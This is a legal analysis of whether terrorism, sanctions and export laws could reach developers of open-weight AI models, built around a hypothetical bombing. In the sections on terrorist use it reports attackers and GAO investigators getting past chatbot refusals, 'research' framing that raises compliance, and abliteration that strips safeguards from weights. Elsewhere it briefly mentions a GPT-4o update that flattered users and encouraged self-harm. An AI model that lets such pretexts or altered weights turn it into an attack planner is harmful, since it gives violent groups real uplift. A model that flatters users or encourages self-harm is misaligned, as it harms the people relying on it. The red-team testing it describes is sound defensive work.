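# Could terrorism, sanctions and export-control laws reach the developers of open-weight AI models?

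## What is an open-weight release, and which laws could follow from it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training. The weights and the architecture, which is the design that determines how the numbers combine, are enough to run the model. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all released models this way. Researchers use these models to study how AI behaves, hospitals can run them without sending patient records to an outside company, and developers adapt them to languages that the big commercial services neglect.

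A company that publishes a model's weights does not know who will download them, and some of those people may belong to a terrorist group. If the group used the model to plan an attack, the company could face prosecution, lawsuits by victims or sanctions enforcement, under laws mostly written for other purposes. No open-weight developer is publicly known to have been convicted or held liable on this basis. Lawyers therefore have to infer the answer from statutes about money, weapons and services, and from cases about encryption software, dangerous books and social media.

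### Serving a model and publishing it

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, and the values of its weights largely determine that output. According to a 2024 report on open models by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, developers set those values by training the model on examples, which for a large language model means trillions of fragments of text. The finished weights are a file of numbers. A reader cannot find a passage about explosives in the file, as they could in a manual, and the content appears only when someone runs the model and asks for it. This matters legally because several of the statutes at issue treat publications more leniently than tools or services, and weights resemble both kinds of thing.

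People often call open-weight models open source, usually wrongly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models. The report also describes other ways developers handle their models. Google kept its Flamingo model to itself. Midjourney lets people use its image generator through an application. Anthropic and OpenAI offer applications too, and also accept requests from other companies' software. OpenAI lets customers adapt some models without receiving the weights. In all these cases the developer keeps control of the weights, whereas users of Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1 can download them.

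A company can publish a model's weights and also sell access to the same model. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* gives the example of Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory that publishes weights and also sells subscriptions and hosted access. A terrorist with a paid Moonshot account and a terrorist who had downloaded the weights would be using the same model, but Moonshot would be running it for the first, while the second would be using a file that Moonshot had published.

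A developer can withdraw a model only while it controls every copy of the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the old one. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users download more than 3 million times a month and which the company could not have recalled. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both off for everyone, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The next day, Lawfare noted, the Chinese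 laboratory Z.ai published GLM-5.2 for anyone to run on their own hardware. If the Commerce Department had sent Z.ai the same letter a week later, the company could not have cut off access to copies people had already downloaded.

### What the developer gives up

Publishing the weights matters in law because the developer does not choose who receives them, cannot see what recipients do with them, and cannot take them back.

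Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, that a single release reaches ordinary users, skilled programmers, professional teams and actors with resources to match the developer's own, and that the developer cannot admit some and shut out others. The French company Mistral went further in 2023 by publishing its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Unlike an exporter of machine tools, a developer who posts weights has no customer names to check against a list.

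Developers can limit access for a while. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is strong at finding software vulnerabilities, and the company first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the weights after further safety tests, and from then on it no longer controlled who had them.

The developer also loses all sight of how the model is used. A company that serves a model from its own computers can check customers' identities, watch for misuse and close accounts. Published weights run on a machine the user owns or rents, which sends no usage data back to the developer. NTIA warned that modified versions of a model can spread and do harm without the developer knowing.

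That ignorance may help the developer, since many of the laws at issue depend on what the accused knew. OpenAI has already made this argument in court about a hosted model. A woman sued the company over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it, and Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Her suit involves neither a terrorism statute nor published weights, but an open-weight developer could make the same argument more strongly because it never handles the conversations. A prosecutor might answer that the developer chose a form of release that guaranteed it would not find out. It is uncertain how far a court would accept that answer.

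Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can withdraw a model by deleting its files, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers. Determined people can still find another copy. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. NTIA observed that large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where authorities can make legal demands of the company that owns the machines, while a small model may sit on a laptop.

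The safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests offer limited comfort after release, because others can remove them from published weights.

After release, the licence is the developer's only remaining control over how a model is used, and it is a weak one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to the Chinese military's alleged use of Llama models, which Meta's terms expressly forbade. Many developers do not try to restrict use. Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence, grants rights so broadly that it leaves no room for limits on use, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). The same paper questions whether copyright protects weights, since copyright requires a human author. If it does not, a developer might have to enforce a ban on violent use through contract alone,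 against people it cannot identify.

Who should answer for a harmful altered copy is therefore an open question, and both the international report and Tse and colleagues leave it open. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues that developers of open models should meet the same legal standards as everyone else, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research. In Washington a bipartisan group of senators wants new civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. That would be new law. The existing laws fall into five kinds:

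- Crimes of supporting terrorism punish people who provide money, goods, services, training or other help for terrorism or to a listed group. American law calls this material support.
- Bans on groups, which Britain calls proscription, make it a crime to belong to a listed organisation or to support it.
- Civil suits let victims of an attack and their families claim damages, sometimes from people who helped the attackers as well as from the attackers.
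- Sanctions forbid dealings with named people, organisations and countries.
- Export controls, in the definition that Cremean (2026) gives, restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders.

### Four questions that recur

Officials, prosecutors and private plaintiffs enforce these laws under different rules, but the same four questions would recur in open-weight cases, though not all four matter under every law. Some support offences do not require an attack to have taken place, and a company can face a civil penalty for violating American sanctions even if it did not know it was doing so.

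The file of weights is the most obvious thing a developer could be said to supply, but developers usually also write instructions for running the model, answer questions on public forums and issue new versions. Each of these may count as a separate act. The later ones matter most, because by then the company may know things it did not know on the day of release.

It is unclear to whom an open-weight release supplies a model. A terrorist or sanctioned group may take the weights from a public website, or from a stranger who altered and reposted them. One lawyer could describe the release as supply to the whole world, including the group, and another as supply to nobody in particular. The question is hardest under laws written with a sender and a receiver in mind. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that export rules suit single transfers between known parties and fit badly when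 AI models give answers to anonymous users around the world. Weights on a public page raise the same problem.

What a developer knew or intended is called the mental element, and it comes in degrees. Any developer knows that someone will misuse a popular model. A developer that has tested its model may also know in which fields it is dangerous. Knowing that a particular group is using the model is a higher degree, and wanting that group to succeed is higher still. The nearest guidance comes from suits against social media companies. Legal scholars writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI imagined a terrorist organisation that repurposes a model to recruit members. They compared this with *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court case about whether platforms had aided the Islamic State, which Twitter won.

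The useful measure of whether a model contributed to an attack is uplift, meaning the help it gives beyond what a person could find by ordinary means such as a web search. An article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point distinguishes a model's capability, which sets the most uplift it could give, from its safeguards, which determine how much it actually gives. For an altered copy, capability is what matters. A court would still have to decide what the attackers would have managed without the model, or with a rival one, and the international report warns that such comparisons are hard to make. Casper and colleagues add that a model often passes through several hands, in several countries, before it reaches its final user, which makes it harder to say whose contribution mattered.

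### The test case

A hypothetical case makes it easier to see where the laws differ. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) uses two in its study of how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might lead to an attack. It is reasonable to assume that the group in such a case would use somebody else's model, since analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, expect terrorists to rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open tools rather than their own systems.

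Suppose a company in the United States trains a capable language model. The company's tests before release show that the model gives more help with explosives than a web search would, but less than an expert would. The company publishes the weights online for anyone to download free, and someone outside the company alters a copy. Fourteen months after the release, members of a group that the US government has designated as a foreign terrorist organization use that copy to plan a bombing in another country. The bomb kills several people, including Americans. Investigators recover the computer and the exchanges on it, so nobody disputes that the group used the model, but how much it helped is still open to argument.

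The test result in this case is realistic. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing it, the model came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on practical biology questions, as Zhang (2026) describes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. OpenAI concluded that the release might add to biological risk, but went ahead after reporting that even the worst-case versions it had built stayed below its threshold for high capability. A finding about explosives might not fall under any threshold, because nearly all the published safety policies that Zhang surveyed set their triggers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for cyberattacks. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) called on laboratories to take conventional attacks about as seriously, which suggests that they do not yet. The company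 in the test case could therefore publish its model without breaking its own rules, even with a record in its files that the model helps with bombs.

The case has three variants, which share the same model, group and attack.

In the first variant, the company had its test results and was generally aware that bad people download things, but it knew of no such user. Nobody had told it about this group or any other.

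In the second variant, the company received a credible warning, some months before the bombing, that the group was using its model. It kept the file online and issued an update. Taking the file down would not have removed the group's existing copy, though it might have made a new one harder to find. The update changed nothing if the members ignored it, but if they installed it, the company had given them something new after it knew who they were.

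In the third variant, members of the group asked the company for help running the model on their own machines, and staff who knew which organisation they belonged to answered them directly. The members never mentioned a bomb, and their questions were ones any customer might ask about memory and installation.

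## Have terrorists used open-weight models?

Terrorists use AI models, and evidence of this grew quickly in 2026. Nearly all of it concerns hosted chatbots, which a company runs on its own computers. Nobody has publicly documented an attack like the one in the test case, in which the attackers downloaded a model's weights and ran the model themselves. The test case is not far-fetched, though, because armed groups already ask chatbots for this kind of help, and anyone can download altered open-weight models that almost never refuse.

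### Documented cases

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works with governments and technology companies, keeps a tracker of public cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant to violence. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the tracker held more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The count covers violent extremism and mass violence as well as terrorism, and a link to a death is much weaker than a finding that AI helped to cause it. The published totals do not separate hosted chatbots from downloaded models, so they do not show how many cases, if any, involved open-weight models.

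The cases that commentators and reporters name tend to involve ChatGPT. Ryan Brobst writes in Breaking Defense that American police called the January 2025 Cybertruck bombing in Las Vegas the first known use of ChatGPT to build an explosive device, and that a Canadian school shooter allegedly consulted it before a deadly attack in February 2026. McElroy (2026) reports in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* that Tech Against Terrorism concluded a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had researched bomb-making on ChatGPT before the November 2025 explosion at Delhi's Red Fort.

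The fullest evidence about an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) writes that she interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, in summer 2025 and early 2026. The study draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports her finding that both main factions had used AI to identify captured military equipment, fix weapons, refine explosive devices, and plan and review attacks. Each had a special unit that put questions to the AI and passed the answers up to commanders, while ordinary fighters generally had no access. Foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, brought laptops, set up accounts and taught selected commanders how to get round refusals.

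The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Meta and DeepSeek have published weights but also offer their models as apps, so the names alone don't show which the fighters used. Other details suggest they used the apps. The units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, and trained users switched accounts when a company blocked one. Running a downloaded model on a laptop requires neither an account nor a subscription. The New York Times also described the militants' AI tools as mostly closed, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If the fighters used DeepSeek's app, DeepSeek was serving them directly.

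Other groups also turn to hosted tools. According to Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Islamic State's Afghan branch published advice on AI in its magazine in 2025, and the first article dealt mainly with cloud-based chatbots and appeared to recommend one from the privacy-focused browser company Brave. Analysts who monitor extremist channels on Telegram told DW that members share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Hosted tools are evidently convenient enough for now, but the magazine's writers were worried about privacy, which gives the group a reason to switch to a model that no company can monitor.

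### What models give to people who ask

In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, posed as attackers and sent requests to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four produced workable plans in under 12 hours. Two gave information on building a vehicle bomb, and two on attacking the electrical grid. The requests triggered safeguards every time, and some accounts were suspended, but the investigators got past the safeguards with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. None of the information was new, but the chatbots assembled in hours what might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

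GAO tested only hosted services, so its results are indirect evidence about open-weight models. They show how much a determined user can get from a model even when a company is monitoring use.

Tech Against Terrorism tested 23 open-weight models and four closed ones in a pilot benchmark published in July 2026, grading nearly 2,500 responses. The prompts covered 26 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, from a list of about 150. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no attempt to trick the model. The testers also varied the stated purpose, so the same request might come from someone who admitted wanting to cause harm or from someone claiming to be a researcher.

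About a third of the responses gave usable uplift. The models refused outright in 57 percent of responses, and in another 15 percent they refused at first but then supplied the material. Describing a request as research raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent. Among models with their safeguards intact, the closed ones were not consistently safer than the open-weight ones. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, did best, while two models from France's Mistral ranked near the bottom.

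The most striking result came from two open-weight models whose safeguards outsiders had already removed. One complied with 89 percent of requests and the other with 100 percent. The technique, usually called abliteration, alters a model's weights so that it loses its tendency to refuse. Both models were available from mainstream download sites at the time of testing.

The 89 and 100 percent figures measure how often the models complied, and a jury would also want to know whether the answers were accurate. A model that complies with every request may still give wrong answers, and removing safeguards can make a model perform worse. Tech Against Terrorism designed and graded the test and campaigns for developers to adopt testing of this kind, so other researchers should repeat the work. On the other hand, the pilot used about the easiest questions an attacker could ask, so people who rephrase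 and persist would probably get more.

A larger run in October covered more than 130 models, and three in five failed. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). In the same run, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 97 with its safeguards and about 3 without them, as Anadolu Ajansı reported in *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (2026).

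According to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026), researchers at Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit security group, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the safeguards on all of them, so the problem is not limited to Llama.

### Does the help amount to much?

Many terrorism specialists doubt that AI has changed terrorism much. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, argue that it makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient without giving terrorists new abilities. Terrorists prefer cheap, reliable, adaptable tools. The Provisional IRA, for example, controlled many of its bombs with a Swiss timer sold to remind motorists that their parking was about to expire. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and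 radiological weapons but never showed a serious operational capability. Chatbots also make things up, which could be dangerous for a bomb-maker.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that lack of knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle to a catastrophic attack. Attackers also need materials and organisation, and a group that depends on local people for recruits and money may not want to massacre them. Broekaert and Clarke take a middle position. They argue that AI makes the worst cases worse but has only a moderate effect on likelier ones, such as attack planning, though small gains can add up.

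Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism and its benchmark, accepts nearly all of the sceptics' argument about what terrorists prefer but draws the opposite conclusion. An open-weight model without safeguards is cheap, simple to use and easy to adapt, and there is no account, no log and no company that can cut off access. It therefore meets the sceptics' criteria unusually well. Hadley also rejects the idea that uplift must come as one decisive paragraph. A model that corrects mistakes and settles doubts along the way may help a lone extremist more than a recipe would.

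He is right that the sceptics' criteria fit open-weight models. The sceptics note that only 13 percent of people in Chad were online in 2025, but this is less of an obstacle here because a model already copied to a laptop needs no connection. However, the argument lacks evidence of adoption. Boko Haram's units had money, laptops and foreign trainers, and by the accounts above they mostly paid for subscriptions. The most capable open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 with its 2.8 trillion weights, are also far too big for a home computer, and the small ones that fit on a laptop generally know less. Hadley expects somebody to solve this by hosting a large model without safeguards as a service. The attackers would then be that host's customers.

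The disagreement is partly about which attacks count. The sceptics have the stronger case on exotic weapons. For ordinary bombs and guns, however, Brobst argues that knowledge, planning and logistics explain much of the difference between the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five, and the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. If so, even modest help with these could lead to many deaths. The test case concerns this kind of help.

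### What a court would need to see

A court deciding whether a developer is responsible for an attack would ask whether the attackers used the developer's model, whether it gave them help they could not have found elsewhere, and whether that help made a difference. The exact standard varies by law, and causation matters most in victims' suits.

Proof that a suspect used a hosted chatbot can come from the company as well as the suspect, because the company may hold the account details, payments and conversations. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI over mass shootings can ask for these records. In *The Handler Was the App*, Dexter Ingram, a former State Department counterterrorism official, points out that the Boko Haram evidence is testimony that nobody has backed with server logs or forensic work. Server logs may well exist for most of the tools the fighters named, but there would be none to request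 for a model running on a laptop.

If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machine, that machine may be the only source of evidence. The program that runs the model may not save conversations, and the user can encrypt or delete any that it does save. If the attackers kept only a printed page of instructions, it would be very hard to tell which model had produced it. A surviving model file may have been altered by several strangers and renamed, but investigators could probably trace its origin by comparing its weights with those of published models. Investigators would have a better chance of finding evidence if the attackers had rented computing power from a commercial data centre.

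A hosted model may change or disappear before the trial, but experts for both sides can rerun a recovered open-weight model, ask it the attackers' questions, and compare its answers with web search results or a rival model's answers. The answers may vary between runs, so the experiment would show what the model tends to say but could not reproduce a lost conversation exactly.

Whether the help was available elsewhere depends partly on what counts as help. GAO found nothing new in its attack plans, only that they were assembled much faster. On a strict reading, that is no uplift, because the information was already public. Tech Against Terrorism counts speed and reliability as help, and measures them by automatically running equivalent web searches and grading the difference. Fifteen of the 27 models in its pilot gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive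 weapons that went beyond what the public sources offered. This result also helps a defendant, because if so many models give dangerous answers, the developer can say that the group would have used a different one.

Showing that the help mattered is harder still. Juelich's interviewees credited AI with more powerful explosives and better use of small units, but her study does not measure the improvement or claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI. In one story from the study, which Ingram retells, fighters kept dying at the trenches around Nigerian army bases, so a commander asked a chatbot how to get motorcycles across. Mechanics then tuned the bikes, the riders dug practice trenches and jumped them until they stopped falling in, and the group took a base. The chatbot, the mechanics and the weeks of practice all contributed, but there is no record of how much each did.

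In the test case, the recovered exchanges contain the group's questions and the model's answers, but they do not show whether the bomb-maker followed the advice or already knew it. The company's test result on explosives makes it more plausible that the model helped, but the company tested the model it released, not the altered copy the group used.

### What a developer could have foreseen

Test results also bear on whether a developer should have expected the harm, a separate question from whether the model caused it. A developer that has read the Waterloo results would struggle to argue that it expected its safeguards to survive publication. According to the Belfer Center paper, leading developers now describe a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as a credible concern in their own reports. That list omits conventional bombs, so a defendant might argue that it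 had no reason to expect a bombing, but GAO's car-bomb results have made that argument harder to make for any model published since November 2026.

A company's own tests before release can show what it foresaw when it published a model, but a benchmark from a year later, in July 2026, cannot. The company in the test case could therefore foresee some misuse involving explosives, though criminal statutes often require more specific knowledge.

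## Could a developer be prosecuted in the US for material support?

A developer that knowingly helps a designated group to run its model could commit a crime under existing American law, even if the help is ordinary technical support and nobody mentions an attack. A developer that only publishes weights for everyone is at much lower legal risk, although no court has ruled on the point. The difference depends on what it means to provide something "to" a terrorist group. The two most useful decisions, neither of which involved an AI model, concern lessons in international law and a student who wrote software for Islamic State.

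### What the two crimes require

Both crimes are in title 18 of the U.S. Code, the collection of federal statutes. Section 2339A, which Congress passed in 1994, covers anyone who provides material support "knowing or intending" that someone will use it to prepare or carry out one of more than thirty listed crimes. These include destroying aircraft, using biological or chemical weapons, and acts of terrorism across national borders. The recipient need not belong to an organisation, so helping a lone bomber would qualify. The maximum sentence is 15 years, or life if somebody dies as a result.

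Section 2339B, enacted in 1996, makes it a crime to knowingly provide material support to a group that the Secretary of State has designated as a foreign terrorist organization. The defendant must know about the designation, or know that the group engages or has engaged in terrorism. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or life if a death results.

Sections 2339A and 2339B require different kinds of knowledge. Suppose a consultant installs accounting software for a man he knows to be Islamic State's treasurer, believing the man only wants to pay salaries. The consultant has probably violated section 2339B, because he knew who his customer was. He has not violated section 2339A, because he did not know that anyone would use the software for an attack.

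Both sections cover attempts and conspiracies, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that an attack took place, or even that the support arrived. The prosecutor does not have to prove uplift either, though uplift could matter for the sentence, since the life maximum applies only if a death "results". In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a drug case, the Supreme Court read similar wording to require proof that the victim would not have died without the defendant's drug. If courts read section 2339B the same way, prosecutors who wanted a life sentence would face the difficulty of showing what a model contributed to a bombing.

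Section 2339B also applies to people and companies outside the United States. Federal courts have jurisdiction over offences that affect American foreign commerce, and over an offender who is later found in the United States, even if everything happened abroad. In principle, an engineer at a Chinese or French laboratory who directly helped a designated group could be arrested while attending a conference in California. The Attorney General can also ask a civil court for an order against someone who is violating the section or is about to. The government might try this against a company that was still distributing a model, but it would first have to persuade the judge that the distribution was a violation, and an order would not affect copies already downloaded.

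### Do weights count as support?

Both sections define material support as "any property, tangible or intangible, or service", including cash, lodging, explosives, training, expert advice and communications equipment. The only exceptions are medicine and religious materials. Until December 2004 the list ended with "other physical assets", so a developer could have argued that it didn't cover software. Congress then replaced the whole definition, and a computer file now fits it fairly easily.

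A defence lawyer might still dispute the word "property". Copyright may not protect weights, and a developer that gives them away cannot stop anyone from copying them, so arguably nobody owns them in the usual sense. I doubt this argument would succeed, because a leading model's weights are expensive to produce and valuable to whoever has them, and the statutory definition is very broad.

The law defines training as teaching "designed to impart a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge", and expert advice as advice "derived from scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge". A model that explains step by step how to wire a detonator imparts a specific skill, but its developer did not design it for that purpose, and the lesson takes place on the group's own computer, perhaps a year after the release. The definition of expert advice is more useful to a prosecutor because it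 does not mention design. It is still awkward, though, to say that the developer gave advice in a conversation it had no part in.

These categories fit a hosted model better than published weights, because the company's own computers produce every answer and send it to the customer. For published weights, a prosecutor would probably call the file property and the developer's help with installing it a service, training or expert advice. The prosecutor would still have to show that the developer supplied the file or the help to the group, which is harder.

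### The Humanitarian Law Project case

The main authority on that question is the Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The plaintiffs, who included a human rights organisation and several Tamil associations, wanted to support only the peaceful activities of two designated groups, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) in Turkey and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. The human rights organisation planned to teach PKK members how to settle disputes through international law and how to petition the United Nations. The plaintiffs had not been charged, but they sued in 1998 because they feared prosecution under section 2339B. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the government had charged about 150 people under that section.

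The plaintiffs argued that a person should be guilty only if he intended to further the group's illegal activities. They lost six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that Congress had required intent in the neighbouring sections but not in this one, so knowledge about the group was enough.

The majority reasoned that even peaceful help could be dangerous because support of any kind frees up other resources, which the group can spend on violence. Support also makes the group look legitimate, which helps it recruit and raise money. The PKK might use its new negotiating skills to buy time and rearm, and petitions to the United Nations might bring in relief money that it could redirect. The Court gave considerable weight to the judgement of Congress and the State Department on these points and did not require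 proof that the plaintiffs' lessons would lead to an attack.

The argument about freed resources applies easily to AI. Boko Haram's units paid for chatbot subscriptions, and a free model they could run themselves would have left that money for something else. On this reasoning, it does not matter whether a group uses a model to design bombs or to translate its magazine, or that the same information is on the web, since the rules for petitioning the United Nations are public too.

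The Court also set a limit, which is the most helpful part of the opinion for open-weight developers. The plaintiffs feared that speaking in favour of Kurdish rights might count as a "service" to the PKK. Roberts answered that section 2339B forbids providing a service "to" a group, and that the word "indicates a connection between the service and the foreign group". The law therefore covers people who promote the group's cause in coordination with it or at its direction, but not those who do so on their own initiative. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that the argument about freed resources had no natural stopping place, and the majority replied that the requirement of coordination or direction provided one.

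A company that posts model weights publicly has no connection with the PKK or anyone else in particular. A prosecutor could answer that the Court was interpreting "service", and that weights are property. A donor who leaves cash at an Islamic State collection point has surely given property to Islamic State, even if he never speaks to anyone. But that donor, unlike the developer, has chosen his recipient. The Court also described the section as a whole as covering only activities that people direct to, coordinate with or carry out under the control of a terrorist group. That description helps the developer whether the weights are property or a service.

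A harder example is someone who leaves a crate of rifles in the square of a town full of Islamic State fighters, with a sign inviting people to help themselves. Most jurors would probably say that he had armed Islamic State, because of who was likely to come past and what rifles are for. The comparison is a poor one for ordinary releases, since a general-purpose model on a mainstream download site attracts mostly programmers and researchers. It would be a better one for a developer who posted the file in a Telegram channel that the group's members use.

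The Court did not decide how much coordination is enough. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked whether any contact with any member would be enough, or a relationship through an intermediary, but the majority declined to answer hypothetical questions. This gap matters for open-weight models because they often reach their users through intermediaries.

### A conviction for sharing software

Thomas Osadzinski was a computer science student in Chicago who supported Islamic State. In 2019 he wrote a program that automatically copied, organised and redistributed the group's videos on the messaging service Telegram, so that they would remain available when the platform deleted accounts. One of the channels he built with it held more than 17,000 files. The Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction for attempting to provide material support in *United States of America v. Thomas Osadzinski* (2024). No appeal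 court has decided a case with facts closer to a software release.

Osadzinski shared the program with people he believed were Islamic State supporters, but all of them were undercover FBI agents. He spent hours over several days teaching one agent to run it. He walked another through it in person after the agent said he would translate the instructions for the group's members. He also wrote an illustrated guide called *Heralds of the Internet* for other supporters. None of this reached Islamic State, but a conviction did not require that because the charge was attempt. The judge sentenced him to 90 months in prison, while the guideline figure was 240 months.

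Prosecutors charged Osadzinski with providing a service by writing and distributing the code, so the Supreme Court's distinction between coordinated and independent activity applied. The trial judge told the jurors that independent activity was lawful, and that they could convict only if Osadzinski had acted in coordination with Islamic State or at its direction. On appeal, Osadzinski argued that he had been an independent advocate, and that answering a group's general call for support did not in itself make someone a criminal. The appeal judges agreed with the general principle but found that he had gone much further, calling him "a self-deputized IT servicer for the Islamic State". He had added English subtitles and narration to the group's videos, asked to meet its members, and offered to organise the channels of its official media offices.

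The company in the test case has done none of this. It wrote a general-purpose program with instructions for every user, gave it to whoever wanted it, and was not responding to a call from a terrorist group. Osadzinski's method of distribution does not set his case apart, though. He planned to publish his archive as a torrent so that nobody could take it down, which is roughly how Mistral released Mixtral. The technology was legal, and the court treated his plan to use it as evidence of what he was trying to do for Islamic State.

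The case is more worrying for people who alter models. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and posts the result for any curious user is in much the same position as the original developer, although a prosecutor could argue more about their motives. Someone who does it because a member of a designated group asked for a model that never refuses, and then shows the member how to run it, is in a position much like Osadzinski's. An intermediate example is a sympathiser who reads a group's appeal for technical help, alters a model in response, and publishes it without contacting anyone. The Seventh Circuit treated Osadzinski's response to an Islamic State video as part of the evidence of coordination, but it also rejected any reading of the law that would punish independent support for a group's views. It left the exact boundary to later cases.

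### Knowing that someone will misuse the model

If people download a model 10 million times and one downloader in a million is malicious, the developer should expect ten malicious users. If each download is by a different person and the chances are independent, the developer can be 99.995 percent sure that at least one user is malicious (1 − 0.999999^10,000,000). At gpt-oss-120b's download rate, a model would reach 10 million downloads in under four months.

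The developer could not name any of the ten. Does it nevertheless know that it is supplying terrorists?

There is a decent argument that it does. Lawyers commonly treat a person who is practically certain of a result as knowing it, and the law does not generally require the person to know any names. Someone who poisons one bottle in a supermarket knows that he will hurt a customer, even though he doesn't know which one. Likewise, a man who hands cash to a masked Islamic State fighter cannot escape conviction on the ground that he never saw the fighter's face. A prosecutor could add that the developer has download figures and has read the research on misuse, so it can estimate the likelihood of terrorist use better than most suppliers can.

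The calculation makes it nearly certain only that some users will be malicious. Section 2339B covers support for a designated organisation, but a malicious user may be a fraudster or a lone extremist. The table adds two invented assumptions for illustration: that a tenth of the malicious users belong to designated groups, and that a tenth of those belong to one particular group.

| Possible fact, after 10 million downloads | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
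|---|---|---|
| A malicious person has the model | 10 | 99.995% |
| A member of some designated group has it | 1 | 63% |
| A member of one particular group has it | 0.1 | 10% |

A 10 percent chance is not knowledge by any definition. Section 2339A is also harder to satisfy because the developer would have to know that someone will use the model to prepare a listed crime, and many malicious users never prepare one.

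But the chances rise with the number of downloads. At a billion downloads, the chance in the bottom row is back at 99.995 percent, and Meta announced in 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion. Many of these are repeat downloads by the same users and their automated systems, so far fewer people have downloaded the models. Even so, I doubt that the developers of the most popular models could honestly claim to believe that no member of Islamic State has ever downloaded one. They also know that Islamic State is a terrorist organisation.

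For these developers, the better defence is that they have not provided anything *to* Islamic State in the sense that the Supreme Court gave the word. Section 2339B has no exception for useful products, and the kind of help does not matter, so the same reasoning would otherwise make criminals of companies that sell phones, publish maps or give away web browsers, even if their products had nothing to do with bombs. Courts tend to avoid readings of criminal statutes that would criminalise so much ordinary business, and they usually resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. The Constitution also requires that an ordinary person have fair notice of what a law forbids. The Humanitarian Law Project lost on that point because the statute clearly covered its planned lessons, but a developer who published a model to the world could argue that neither the statute nor the cases gave it fair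 notice.

A prosecutor might try to distinguish weights from phones by pointing to the developer's own tests, which showed that the model helps with explosives. That evidence would be relevant to section 2339A, where the use matters, but it doesn't establish that the developer knew what someone was going to do with the model, as the section requires.

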